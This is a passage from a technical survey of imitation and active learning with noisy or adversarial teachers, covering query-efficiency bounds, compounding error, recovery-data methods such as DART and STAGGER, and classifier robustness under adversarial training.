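The theorem measures success by the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between runs of the learned policy and runs of the clean one. If the clean policy is deterministic, a distance of ε costs at most 4ε times the largest reward an episode can pay. To get within ε with failure probability δ, it is enough to have on the order of

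$$n \approx \frac{(1+\eta\kappa)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}\,\varepsilon}$$

recordings, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The constant κ limits how much more often the noise may pick an action than the policies themselves do, among the actions they ever take. It is 1 for deterministic policies. Two of the powers of 1 − η come from noise in a single label, and the other H come from slips that send the recording somewhere else. With a clean teacher, the horizon drops out of the bound.

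The exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Sriraman and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which one wrong action leads to a dead end. Every method that learns only from recordings needs exponentially many recordings on this chain, even though the clean policy is deterministic and the learner knows the noise. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) had already described a task that requires on the order of 2^H noisy recordings. In that task, the probability of the teacher's most likely action exceeds that of the second most likely by more than 25 percentage points in every state on the clean policy's path.

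### Asking on the learner's own states

Suppose the learner instead runs its own policy and asks the same noisy teacher what to do in each state it reaches. The teacher is still wrong about as often, but the arm does not carry out the wrong answers. A wrong answer therefore doesn't move the mug, and the next question is as useful as it would have been after a correct one.

Both proofs bound how much a small error in fitting the noisy teacher can grow when measured against the clean policy. The table gives the growth factors, leaving out constants and the term 1 + ηκ, which appears in both.

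| Noise η | Recordings, H = 50 | Recordings, H = 200 | Own states, any H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 32,000 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 1.7 billion | 1.23 |

Recordings remain usable while the teacher makes fewer than about one mistake per episode, so a noise level of 1 percent does little harm in a 50-step episode. With more mistakes than that, the factor soon becomes enormous.

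A small growth factor is useful only if some algorithm can fit the noisy teacher well on states that keep changing as the policy changes. NAIL does this by keeping a weight on every candidate policy. It runs the weighted mixture, has the teacher label every state in the run, and raises the weights of the candidates that gave those labels high probability. It needs on the order of H² log|Π| / ((1−η)²ε²) runs, where H is the horizon, which is within a factor of about H of the best possible.

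At moderate horizons, NAIL's bound is no better than the offline method's bound for learning from recordings. At 50 steps, the bounds are about 310,000 runs for NAIL and 210,000 recordings for the offline method. At 200 steps, they are about 5 million runs and 1.6 trillion recordings. These figures use η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ignore constants and the log|Π| term, and allow the clean policy itself to be random, without any limit κ.

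If the clean policy is deterministic, the advantage appears much earlier. A variant called NAILGUN needs on the order of log|Π| / (ε(1−α(1+ρ))²) runs, where α is an upper limit on the noise level and ρ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any single action. The horizon does not appear in this bound. With α and ρ both 0.1, it comes to about 13 runs, compared with about 2,600 recordings at 50 steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. NAILGUN also does not require knowledge of the noise, only that α(1+ρ) < 1, which guarantees that the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the teacher always makes the same mistake, ρ is 1 and the noise level has to stay below one half, but the teacher can be wrong most of the time if the wrong answers are spread over many actions.

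### Two experiments with language models

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The usual interactive method there is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model responds to each token.

The first task was to add 31 digits modulo 7, writing down the running total after each digit. At each step, the noisy teacher replaced its answer with a random digit with probability 0.2, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 1 recording in 340 was free of errors. Likewise, once the student had written a wrong total, the teacher's answers to the student's text were random.

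Behavior cloning learned nothing from more than a million noisy recordings, and two standard versions of on-policy distillation learned nothing from a similar amount of interaction. Two versions of the method suggested by the theory reached perfect accuracy. The standard versions sample each of the student's tokens from its predicted probabilities, while the new ones always take the most probable token. Sampling makes the student err more often, and in this experiment one early mistake made the rest of the teacher's answers useless. Interaction therefore helped only when the student reached states where the teacher was still informative. Randomness in the student's choices did harm only when there was a lot of it.

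With a clean teacher, behavior cloning learned fastest. In some runs with shorter sums or less noise, it learned better from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones.

This noise was designed to be close to the worst case. The second task used GSM-8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and added noise by sampling the teacher at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. The teacher solved 60 percent of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. The student solved 9 percent before training. With the temperature-1 teacher, every interactive method clearly beat cloning, and the best reached about 40 percent. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and standard distillation ended at or near zero, but the "reverse" version of the new method still improved on the original 9 percent. The paper contradicts itself about the "forward" version, which its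 appendix lists among the successes but its main text leaves out.

In the reverse version, a student can learn from a teacher that gets everything wrong because it uses the probability that the teacher assigns to each token the student wrote. A high temperature flattens these probabilities but keeps their order, so the student can still learn which tokens the teacher rates as more likely. A person who answers each query with one action provides much less information. The addition task is closer to this case, because the forward version succeeded there with a single sampled answer per step.

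In these results, the advantage of interaction grows with the noise, which counts against the idea that a learner becomes more fragile by gathering its own labels. But the results do not test the effect of choosing queries, because the learner asks about every state it visits, 31 in each sum. Sriraman and colleagues compare asking with not asking, so their theorems give no value for the advantage G of a query rule over the random baseline.

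The model also assumes that η is the same in every state. This assumption fails for a person who becomes less reliable in unfamiliar situations, and a half-trained policy visits many such situations.

### Asking only when the answer could change the action

Sekhari and colleagues analyze a learner that does select its queries, and they let the teacher's reliability vary from state to state. A state's margin is the probability of the teacher's most likely answer minus the probability of its second most likely answer. If the teacher says "left" 90 percent of the time and "right" 10 percent, the margin is 0.8. Here the clean policy, which the learner tries to match, always takes the teacher's most likely answer.

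Their algorithm, RAVIOLI, runs its own policy and decides in each state whether to ask. With two actions, the rule is easy to state. Let g(s) be the probability of "right" minus the probability of "left". The learner has an estimate of g, and it also keeps track of every other model in its class that comes close to its estimates on the states it has asked about. Let w(s) be the largest difference at s between the current estimate and any of those other models. The learner asks when

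$$|\hat g(s)| \le w(s),$$

which means that some model it cannot yet rule out might prefer the other action. For example, an estimate of 0.4 leads to a query if w is 0.5, but not if w is 0.3.

Unlike uncertainty sampling, RAVIOLI stops querying the teacher in a state where the teacher is split 60 to 40 once w falls below 0.2. It also stops in a 51-to-49 state, but only once w falls below 0.02, which takes far more data. When RAVIOLI does not query, it takes the clean policy's action with high probability, so its mistakes happen in states where it queries the teacher.

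For a finite class of models, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of queries over T episodes is at most

$$N \lesssim H\sum_{h=1}^{H} T_{\varepsilon,h} + \frac{H}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_h\,\log|\mathcal{F}_h|$$

for any ε one cares to choose. Here T_{ε,h} is the number of episodes in which the clean policy would meet a state with margin at most ε at step h, and F_h is the class of models for that step. E_h is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of states in which each one can still bring a surprise, because some model nearly matches the truth on all the earlier states but not on that one. For linear models it is about the number of features.

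The first term counts only states on the clean policy's path, not other states that the learner or the noisy teacher would reach. This is relevant to the warning from Hoque and colleagues that people may give unreliable answers far from the states they would visit themselves. The proof can ignore states off the path because a run leaves the path only by taking a different action in some state on it. If the margin in that state is large, the learner can go wrong only while w is also large, and each query in such a state helps to shrink w, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Each time, the rest of the episode may be lost and may use up to H queries, which gives the factor H.

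If every state on the clean path has a margin above ε, the first term disappears. The total number of queries then stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many episodes the arm runs, whereas DAgger makes H queries per episode. The bound still depends heavily on the teacher. It is 16 times as large for a margin of 0.2 (a 60-to-40 split) as for a margin of 0.8.

The theorem also quantifies the earlier point that a near-even split matters more for a policy than for a classifier. In the one-step version, a state with margin at most ε adds at most ε to the expected loss, but over many steps it can add up to H, the number of steps. With ε = 0.02 and 50 steps, the most that an ambiguous state can add rises from 0.02 to 50.

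The bound on lost reward has the same form as the bound on queries but without the eluder dimension. So if the right behavior has many possible rare exceptions, the learner asks more questions but keeps the same performance guarantee. Even in the one-step problem, the number of queries must depend on some measure of this kind. Sekhari and colleagues prove a lower bound on queries that grows with a version of the star number. They also give a class of models for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries in T rounds loses at least √T.

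The RAVIOLI experiment used cart-pole with a teacher that matched the theory's assumption. The teacher answered correctly whenever the cart was within the range of positions that the optimal policy visits, and at random everywhere else. RAVIOLI took more episodes than DAgger to learn the task but made far fewer queries. For the same number of queries, it also did better than a version of itself that asked at every step, even when that version received perfect labels. This comparison is close to a fair test of whether choosing queries helps, though the version that asked at every step got labels for whole runs in order instead of for a random sample of states. The experiment did not include pushes to the cart, so the result concerns only robustness to the teacher's errors.

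The experiment used an approximation of the algorithm, because computing w(s) exactly requires searching through every model the learner has not ruled out, which is feasible for linear models but not for neural networks. Sekhari and colleagues replaced the search with a penalty term, and a badly chosen penalty mostly led to poor policies. The guarantee assumes that one of the models in the class describes the teacher correctly and that the teacher's errors are random. A teacher that lies deliberately could make the learner rule out the correct model, and the learner might then stop querying in the states where it is wrong.

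### Choosing every question in advance

The method in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) avoids part of this danger by selecting all the queries before the teacher answers any. The learner first explores the environment with no goal and stores the states and actions it encounters. It then asks the teacher whether particular actions in particular states are good or bad, learns a reward function from the answers, and plans a policy that maximizes it.

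The query rule selects the stored pair on which two models can differ most while nearly agreeing on all the pairs chosen so far. The rule does not use the answers, so the learner can submit all its queries at once. A false answer can distort the fitted reward, but it cannot misdirect later queries as it does in binary search. However, the learner also cannot concentrate its queries where the answers turn out to be surprising.

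Kong and Yang assume bounded noise, and their noise margin Δ is the gap between one half and the teacher's highest error probability. (It is half as large as the margin in RAVIOLI's analysis.) A teacher who is right at least 80 percent of the time has Δ = 0.3. To label every stored pair correctly with high probability, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

queries, up to logarithmic factors, where dim measures the complexity of the class of reward models. Going from Δ = 0.3 to Δ = 0.1 multiplies the bound by 9, and going to 0.02 multiplies it by 225. The number does not depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. Once the reward labels are right, a better policy requires more exploration but no more questions.

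Kong and Yang simulated small random tasks with two steps, 20 states and five features, averaging over 100 trials. At Δ = 0.05, the noise is severe, since the teacher may be right only slightly more than 55 percent of the time on the hardest pairs. Even so, the active learner needed about 70 queries to find a policy within 0.02 of the best possible reward, while the random baseline, a passive learner that drew its queries at random from the same stored pairs, needed about 200.

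With 100 queries, the active learner's error was 0.005 at Δ = 0.1, 0.02 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.05 at Δ = 0.02, so reducing the margin fivefold increased the error tenfold. Noise therefore hurts the active learner, but telling whether its advantage shrinks requires comparing these errors with the passive learner's at the same margins. The simulation also changed Δ by removing states whose answers were too ambiguous, so a larger margin meant a different task rather than a more careful teacher on the same task.

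### When an adversary flips preferences

In preference learning, the learner can limit the harm from wrong answers by deciding how far to trust each one. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies this in a one-step problem. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, picks two actions, such as two responses, and is told which one the teacher prefers. An adversary may reverse up to C of these answers. It sees the chosen pair and the teacher's answer before deciding whether to reverse it, which makes it stronger than the adversary Chen and colleagues considered. Regret is the total reward lost by choosing actions other than the best available.

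The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to estimate the weights. Let u be its uncertainty about a comparison, which is large when earlier comparisons reveal little about how the features of these two actions differ. The algorithm, RCDB, prefers pairs with high estimated reward and high uncertainty. When it fits the reward, however, it gives the answer the weight

$$w = \min\{1, \alpha/u\}.$$

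The most informative comparisons therefore get the least weight. One false answer can shift the estimate by an amount proportional to w × u, and the weight keeps this product at or below α. With α proportional to 1/C, all C false answers together shift the estimate about as much as the ordinary randomness in honest answers does. Without the weights, an adversary could save its false answers for comparisons of a new kind, where a single answer largely determines the estimate.

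This is the opposite of importance weighting, which raises the weight of cases the learner seldom asks about. A learner therefore cannot fully correct for an unrepresentative sample while fully guarding against false answers.

The regret of RCDB is on the order of

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa},$$

up to logarithmic factors. In this formula κ is a different constant from the one in the noisy-teacher bound: it is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, and leaving out κ, the two terms are equal at 100 flips, or 1 percent of the answers. At 1,000 flips the second term is as large as the number of rounds, and the guarantee is nearly empty.

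The slope of the Bradley-Terry formula is small when one action is much better than the other. A refined version of the algorithm removes κ from the √T term but not from the term with C, because an adversary can choose to flip the lopsided comparisons. Asking easy questions helps when the teacher is tired but honest, since such a person rarely gets them wrong, but it doesn't protect against someone who lies on purpose.

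The weights slow learning down because the learner discounts honest answers along with false ones. Suppose there are 4 features and the learner prepares for 20 flips, with the other constants set to 1, so that α is 0.1. If the learner keeps repeating a new kind of comparison, the first answer gets a weight of 0.1, and the first ten together count for about as much as 1.2 answers at full weight. An answer gets full weight only after about 180 comparisons. If all the answers were honest, a learner without weights would reach a good estimate much sooner.

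The learner rarely knows C, so it has to choose how many flips to tolerate. If the true number of flips stays below that tolerance, the regret bound contains the tolerance in place of C. In the example with 10 features and 10,000 rounds, a tolerance of 100 adds about 1,000 to a bound of 1,000, and a tolerance of 500 adds about 5,000, even if nobody flips anything. If the flips exceed the tolerance, regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this trade-off is unavoidable for ordinary contextual bandits. An algorithm with nearly optimal regret under honest answers cannot also keep its regret from growing linearly once the number of corrupted rounds passes the order of √T.

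This proven trade-off between speed and robustness to a noisy teacher comes from how much weight the learner gives the teacher's answers, not from which comparisons it selects. RCDB queries the teacher in every round, so it saves no queries. Its regret measures the reward lost while learning.

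## Where the queried states lie and recovery from disturbances

A policy can be left unable to recover from mistakes if its teacher only answers queries about states on the teacher's own path, even if every answer is correct. Once a robot arm trained by behavioral cloning has tipped over a mug, one mistake leads to the next, and each takes the arm further from the states in its data. Researchers call this compounding error. Its cause is covariate shift, the mismatch between the states in the data and the states the policy reaches.

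Ross and colleagues cite a small example from Kääriäinen. A learner predicts each symbol of a sequence from the one before, and errs with probability ε when the previous symbol is correct. If it has to build on its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes over H steps can reach

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the policy is given the correct previous symbol every time. The formula applies to a two-symbol sequence in which a slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip cancels it. An outside disturbance can have the same effect as the first slip, even on a policy that would never slip by itself.

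### When recordings are enough

Bounds that grow with H² made behavior cloning look like a poor method for long tasks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that it does much better than those bounds suggest. They assume a deterministic teacher whose policy belongs to the learner's class Π, and a learner that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. After n recordings, the lost reward is then at most on the order of

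$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where R is the most reward that an episode can pay. The horizon matters only if longer episodes pay more.

Counting whole episodes shows why. If a candidate policy would depart from the teacher at some point in 5 percent of episodes, the chance that 200 recordings contain no such departure is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the recordings almost certainly rule it out. Any remaining candidate departs from the teacher in few episodes, and each of those episodes loses at most R. The older analysis was too pessimistic because it combined two incompatible assumptions. It allowed errors to fill whole episodes, which keeps the error rate per step high, but also assumed that each error ruins all the steps after it.

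Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the teacher during the learner's own runs cannot improve on this in general, when efficiency is measured by the number of episodes. Interaction can still help when the policy class allows a separate policy for every step, because the factor H then returns. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss from a given number of recordings stayed level or fell slightly as episodes grew longer.

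The guarantee limits how often the policy's own actions take it off the teacher's path, but not what the policy does after a disturbance pushes it off. Two policies can match the teacher in every recorded state and behave quite differently in an unrecorded one, so a policy can clone the teacher optimally and still have no ability to recover.

### Counting answers instead of episodes

Li and Zhang (2024) reply in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that the result changes if the teacher's effort is measured by the number of labeled states. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, draws one state at random from the run, asks the teacher about that state alone, and updates the policy before the next run. After N labels, the lost reward is at most on the order of uH log|Π|/N, where u is again the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over right afterwards.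 In recordings, N labels cover only N/H episodes, so the bound for cloning is RH log|Π|/N, which is larger by a factor of R/u.

For an arm that earns up to 1 per step over 100 steps, with u = 2, that factor is 50. STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as an interactive answer costs less than 50 times as much as a recorded step. If a dropped mug breaks and ends the task, u approaches R and STAGGER's advantage disappears. Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,000 steps per episode. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the two easier ones.

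STAGGER picks a state at random from those the learner visited, instead of those the teacher visited, and doesn't use a query rule such as uncertainty sampling. Its success therefore doesn't show that informed selection helps, and a query rule that selects from the learner's runs should be compared with STAGGER as its random baseline.

The same paper gives an example in which recordings and queries each fail on their own. The teacher drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, from which a driver who knows the right action can return. The teacher never makes that mistake, so no recording contains the rest area, and a cloned policy that ends up there gets stuck. A single label in the rest area is worth more than hundreds on the slope, but STAGGER's early policies keep falling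 off the cliff before they can reach the rest area and query the teacher. A learner that starts from recordings of the edge and then makes a few queries learns the task with a small fraction of the labeling. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, 800 recorded steps were a good start, while 200 left too much of the edge unexplored.

### Small errors in continuous actions

These guarantees require the learner to reproduce the teacher's actions exactly in most states, which is reasonable for discrete actions such as "left" and "right" but not for continuous ones such as joint speeds. A network that should output 0.5 may output 0.4999, which counts as a disagreement at every step. The effect of such deviations depends on whether they die out or grow.

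Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's deviations from its teacher can grow exponentially with the horizon. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10 percent, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100. Exponential growth can occur even in systems where the effect of any single disturbance fades quickly, both under the teacher's control and with no control.

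The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own teacher. Each teacher keeps its own world stable but would destabilize the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell the worlds apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either teacher. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore destabilizes one of the worlds, where its small errors compound.

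More complicated policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can escape this result. But when the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from the teacher's ordinary runs can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. If the teacher's runs are instead spread widely enough around their usual course, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain behavior cloning. A query rule can therefore help or hurt recovery, depending on whether it widens or narrows the region that the labels cover.

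### Three ways to obtain recovery data

| Source | States that receive labels | Who supplies the action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries on the learner's runs | Those the current policy reaches | The teacher | The robot has to make its mistakes for real |
| Noise while the teacher acts | Those a few knocks away from the teacher's path | The teacher | The teacher has to work against the noise |
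| Synthesis | Those a program places near a recorded path | A controller or a search in simulation | The generated actions may be wrong |

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) made noise injection a serious alternative to DAgger with their method *DART*. While the teacher steers, the software adds random disturbances to the commands, and the teacher has to correct for them. The software records the action the teacher intended, whereas the noisy teacher discussed earlier makes wrong actions that end up in the data as labels.

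DART shapes the noise to resemble the policy's own mistakes. It trains a policy on the first demonstrations, compares its actions with the teacher's on held-out ones, and computes the covariance of the differences,

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

If the policy's errors are mostly sideways, so is the noise added to the next demonstrations. A second step scales the noise to the total error expected of the final policy, which the user has to guess.

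On four MuJoCo tasks, DART performed as well as DAgger. With Humanoid, a simulated human figure, the noise reduced the teacher's reward during data collection by only 5 percent, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 percent less than the teacher. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. From 40 demonstrations each, cloning succeeded 49 percent of the time and DART 79 percent. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72 percent, possibly because the people found the robot hard to steer.

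### Plain noise against adaptive methods

DART and DAgger both need several rounds, in which the current policy determines what data to collect next. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argues that these rounds are unnecessary. Their method records half the demonstrations normally and half with noise of a fixed size in random directions, then runs behavior cloning once. The paper proves that, for smooth systems that the teacher keeps stable, the error grows at most linearly with the horizon.

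Random directions are enough because the noise enters the system through the actions, just as a policy's mistakes do. The system amplifies both in the same directions, so the demonstrations spread furthest where recovery matters most.

The clean half is also necessary, because training only on recoveries can damage ordinary performance. Suppose a system moves by exactly the commanded amount, and the teacher always commands a return to the origin. A clean run reaches the origin in one step and stays there. If the noise has many dimensions, nearly every later state in a noisy run lies at about the same distance from the origin, with almost none close to it. A policy can therefore fit all the noisy recordings perfectly and still be wrong at the origin, where it will spend its time.

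Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Humanoid and on Half-Cheetah, a running two-legged figure, with 300 steps per episode. They divided the demonstration budget for DAgger and DART into five equal rounds. Sufficiently large plain noise did about as well as either method on Half-Cheetah, but DAgger and DART fell behind it on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's early policies and to an overly aggressive noise shape in DART. The first explanation is plausible, since a fall ends the episode and so also reduces the number of labels per run. But they did not test either explanation separately, and they left the error bars out of the Humanoid plot.

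The older DART experiments had led to the opposite conclusion, that noise in random directions performs badly and produces unsafe policies. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of noise. Laskey and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of Humanoid's 17 controls, for a typical total size of about 4.1. The largest total Zhang and colleagues used on their version of the task was 0.25. On Half-Cheetah, where they went up to 1, more noise helped as long as they recorded the intended actions, but recording the noisy actions instead was catastrophic.

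They also study action chunking, which addresses compounding error without any recovery data. The policy observes the state, commits to a short sequence of actions, and carries it out before observing again. If the system settles by itself, small errors fade during each sequence before the policy can react to them and make them worse. Chunking improved success at a simulated tool-hanging task in which a low-level controller keeps the arm stable, but failed badly on Half-Cheetah, which has no such controller. Chunking also delays the policy's response to disturbances. A policy that carries out 32 actions at 20 per second can go up to 1.6 seconds without responding to a bump, and until then only a low-level controller can correct for it.

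### Synthesized recoveries

A program can also generate recovery data after the teacher has finished. In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) start with HG-DAgger, in which the teacher takes over when things go wrong. They add displaced copies of the states around each recorded intervention and use a simple controller to generate actions that lead smoothly back to the recorded path. To set the size of the displacement, they blend the policy's actions with the recorded ones in different proportions, measure in simulation how far from the recording the blended runs settle, and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

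The experiment used a flat three-jointed arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles, with a motion-planning program as the teacher. Behavior cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0 percent of attempts.

| Training data | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| With calibrated noise | 82.0 | 86.2 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| With the largest fixed noise | 83.2 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 84.8 |

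With calibrated noise, two rounds of interventions did slightly better than four rounds without it, so the synthetic recoveries reduced the teacher's work. Calibrated noise performed about as well as the best fixed noise level, which has to be found by search. In a photorealistic simulation of reaching a lever in an engine room, one round of HG-DAgger succeeded 57.4 percent of the time, no better than behavior cloning at 58.0 percent. Adding calibrated noise to the same interventions gave 68.8 percent, but with only three repetitions and standard errors of 4 to 6 percentage points.

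The best noise level shrank as the policy improved, from between 8 and 16 typical steps of the arm in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth. This makes sense if the only disturbances are the policy's own mistakes, which get smaller with training. Outside disturbances, such as a person bumping the table, do not shrink as the policy improves, so noise matched to the policy's own error, as in DART and Policy-Calibrated DAgger, may become too small to prepare a good policy for them. DAgger has the same limitation, because a nearly perfect policy mostly visits states on the teacher's path.

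In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) build thousands of runs from one demonstration. Their system, PGDG, varies the demonstrated movement in a physics simulator and keeps only runs that complete the task. It favors runs that stray far enough from the demonstration to require a recovery, but not so far that recovery rarely works. It then discards near-duplicates and searches for better actions in the riskiest states that remain.

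In simulation, success at flipping a large cardboard box with two arms was 93 percent, compared with 38 percent when the training data only shifted the demonstration to new object positions. Gains over the same baseline on three other tasks were between 22 and 33 points. Discarding near-duplicates helped on all four tasks. Without that step, adding runs did not reliably improve the policy, because the extra runs clustered around a few stable solutions. Selection widened the coverage of recoveries here, although one might fear that a learner that concentrates its queries would narrow it.

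### Average error and worst case

Whether selection widens or narrows coverage depends on which error the rule is designed to reduce. Suppose 95 percent of mugs are light and the arm fails with 4 percent of them, while 5 percent are heavy and it fails with 40 percent of those. Its overall failure rate is 5.8 percent. If 100 more labels for either kind of mug would halve the failure rate for that kind, labeling light mugs would lower the overall rate to 3.9 percent, while labeling heavy mugs would lower it only to 4.8 percent. A rule designed to reduce average error would therefore choose light mugs and leave the failure rate for heavy mugs at 40 percent, whereas a rule designed to reduce worst-case error would choose heavy mugs and lower that rate to 20 percent.

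Many query rules for policies aim to improve average-case performance. RAIL-DA, for example, favors states that the learner's simulated runs visit often. A state that only a push can produce hardly ever appears in those runs, so it gets almost no queries, however much the candidate policies disagree about it. ThriftyDAgger, which estimates whether the robot can still finish the task, is closer to a worst-case rule, but it too applies only to states that the robot reaches in training.

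*An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* by Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019) describes the opposite case, in which active selection makes robustness cheaper. There is no teacher. The learner trains by trial and error in a simulator whose settings, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, it can choose, and each choice costs one simulated run. Let η(p) be the policy's expected return at setting p. Instead of the average of η(p), the learner maximizes

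$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(p) \mid \eta(p) \le q_{0.1}\big],$$

where q₀.₁ is the 10th percentile of returns. This is the average over the worst tenth of settings, so good results at easy settings cannot hide a collapse at a hard one.

An earlier method, EPOpt, estimates this by running 240 episodes at random settings in every training round, learning from the worst 24 and discarding the rest. EffAcTS, the active version, first uses 15 to 30 runs to learn how return depends on the setting. It chooses settings where it predicts the policy will do badly, with some exploration, and fits a fourth-degree polynomial to the results. It then draws a large batch of random settings, predicts the return at each without running any episodes, and collects 15 to 30 training episodes from the predicted worst tenth.

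This reduced the number of episodes by 75 to 87.5 percent. On Half-Cheetah and a one-legged hopping robot, the policies kept their performance across torso masses from 3 to 9, except that with the smallest budget the hopper was unstable in one part of the range. With the larger budgets, most of the reduction in episodes remained when friction also varied.

The comparison uses EPOpt's published figures at its full budget, so it does not show how well random settings would have done with 60 episodes per round. The prediction of the worst tenth was also sometimes far off. With 30 episodes for learning the curve and 30 for training, the best setting in the predicted worst tenth typically lay near the 12th percentile, but it once reached the 48th, and with another split of the budget it reached the 98th. A smooth polynomial may also miss a narrow range of settings in which the policy fails, just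 as an active classifier can miss the short exceptional stretch on the shelf.

### Which tests included a disturbance

Foster and colleagues, Li and Zhang, Laskey and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and Kantor all measured ordinary return or success. Starting positions varied, as did the obstacles in some tasks, but nothing pushed the robot, changed its weight or altered its observations during the test. DART adds noise only while the teacher is demonstrating. These experiments show that recovery data protects a policy from its own mistakes, but we can only infer that it also protects against outside disturbances.

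Narayanaswami and colleagues changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction at test time, but only within the ranges used in training. Dai and colleagues likewise varied the object's position, weight and friction within the training ranges. They also tested the policies outside the training conditions by moving them from the simulator to a real robot, where the cardboard box gave way under pressure and slipped more easily than the rigid simulated one. On the box-flipping task, the policy with recovery data dropped from 93 to 82 percent and the one without it from 38 to 35, so the gap narrowed from 55 points to 47. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so that narrowing could easily be chance.

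PGDG without near-duplicate removal is a closer match to a random baseline, and it did worse than the full system on all four tasks when weight and friction varied. Dai and colleagues did not repeat that comparison with weight and friction fixed, so the results cannot show whether selection helps more or less as conditions get harder.

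## Classifier experiments comparing selected with random labels

The robot studies rarely compare selected and random queries both with and without a disturbance, but this comparison exists for image classifiers. In *Robust Active Learning*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained 15,105 networks to compare ten query rules with random sampling. They used four sets of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They tested three network designs on CIFAR-10 and one on each of the other sets, for a total of six test beds.

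The experiments used an attack program that makes barely noticeable changes to test pictures to make the network misclassify them. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the program could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Robustness here means the percentage of altered test pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The attacker adds nothing to the pool from which the learner picks its queries.

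### Accuracy on altered pictures

Under ordinary training, selection helped on clean pictures. Many of the selection rules use entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. On SVHN, labeling the pictures with the highest entropy gave 91.05 percent accuracy, compared with 87.53 percent for labeling pictures chosen at random. But no rule on any test bed produced a network that classified more than 0.20 percent of the altered pictures correctly.

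Networks trained on random labels also had near-zero accuracy on altered pictures, between 0 and 0.19 percent, so Guo and colleagues' results do not support their reading of this as a weakness of active learning. Ordinary training causes it, whichever pictures are used. *CÆNL* (2026) reports the same outcome with a newer query rule: its networks got zero or one of 5,000 altered pictures right, and under weaker attacks the rule had no overall advantage over random sampling. Because every learner scored near zero, these results cannot reveal a trade-off between sample efficiency and robustness.

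Guo and colleagues then added adversarial training, a standard defense. In every pass through the labeled pictures, the software attacks each one and trains the network on the altered version with the correct label. Robustness rose to between 18 and 64 percent, and the query rules now gave different results. The table gives clean accuracy and then robustness, in percent, after the last round of queries, when the learner had 5,000 labels on MNIST, 10,000 on SVHN and 25,000 on CIFAR-10.

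| Query rule | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10, VGG16 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.3 / 63.9 | 81.3 / 28.2 | 70.0 / 35.7 |
| Highest entropy | 98.5 / 51.9 | 71.0 / 21.6 | 66.7 / 29.4 |
| Core-set (far from labeled pictures) | 98.6 / 53.8 | 84.0 / 23.7 | 70.1 / 32.2 |
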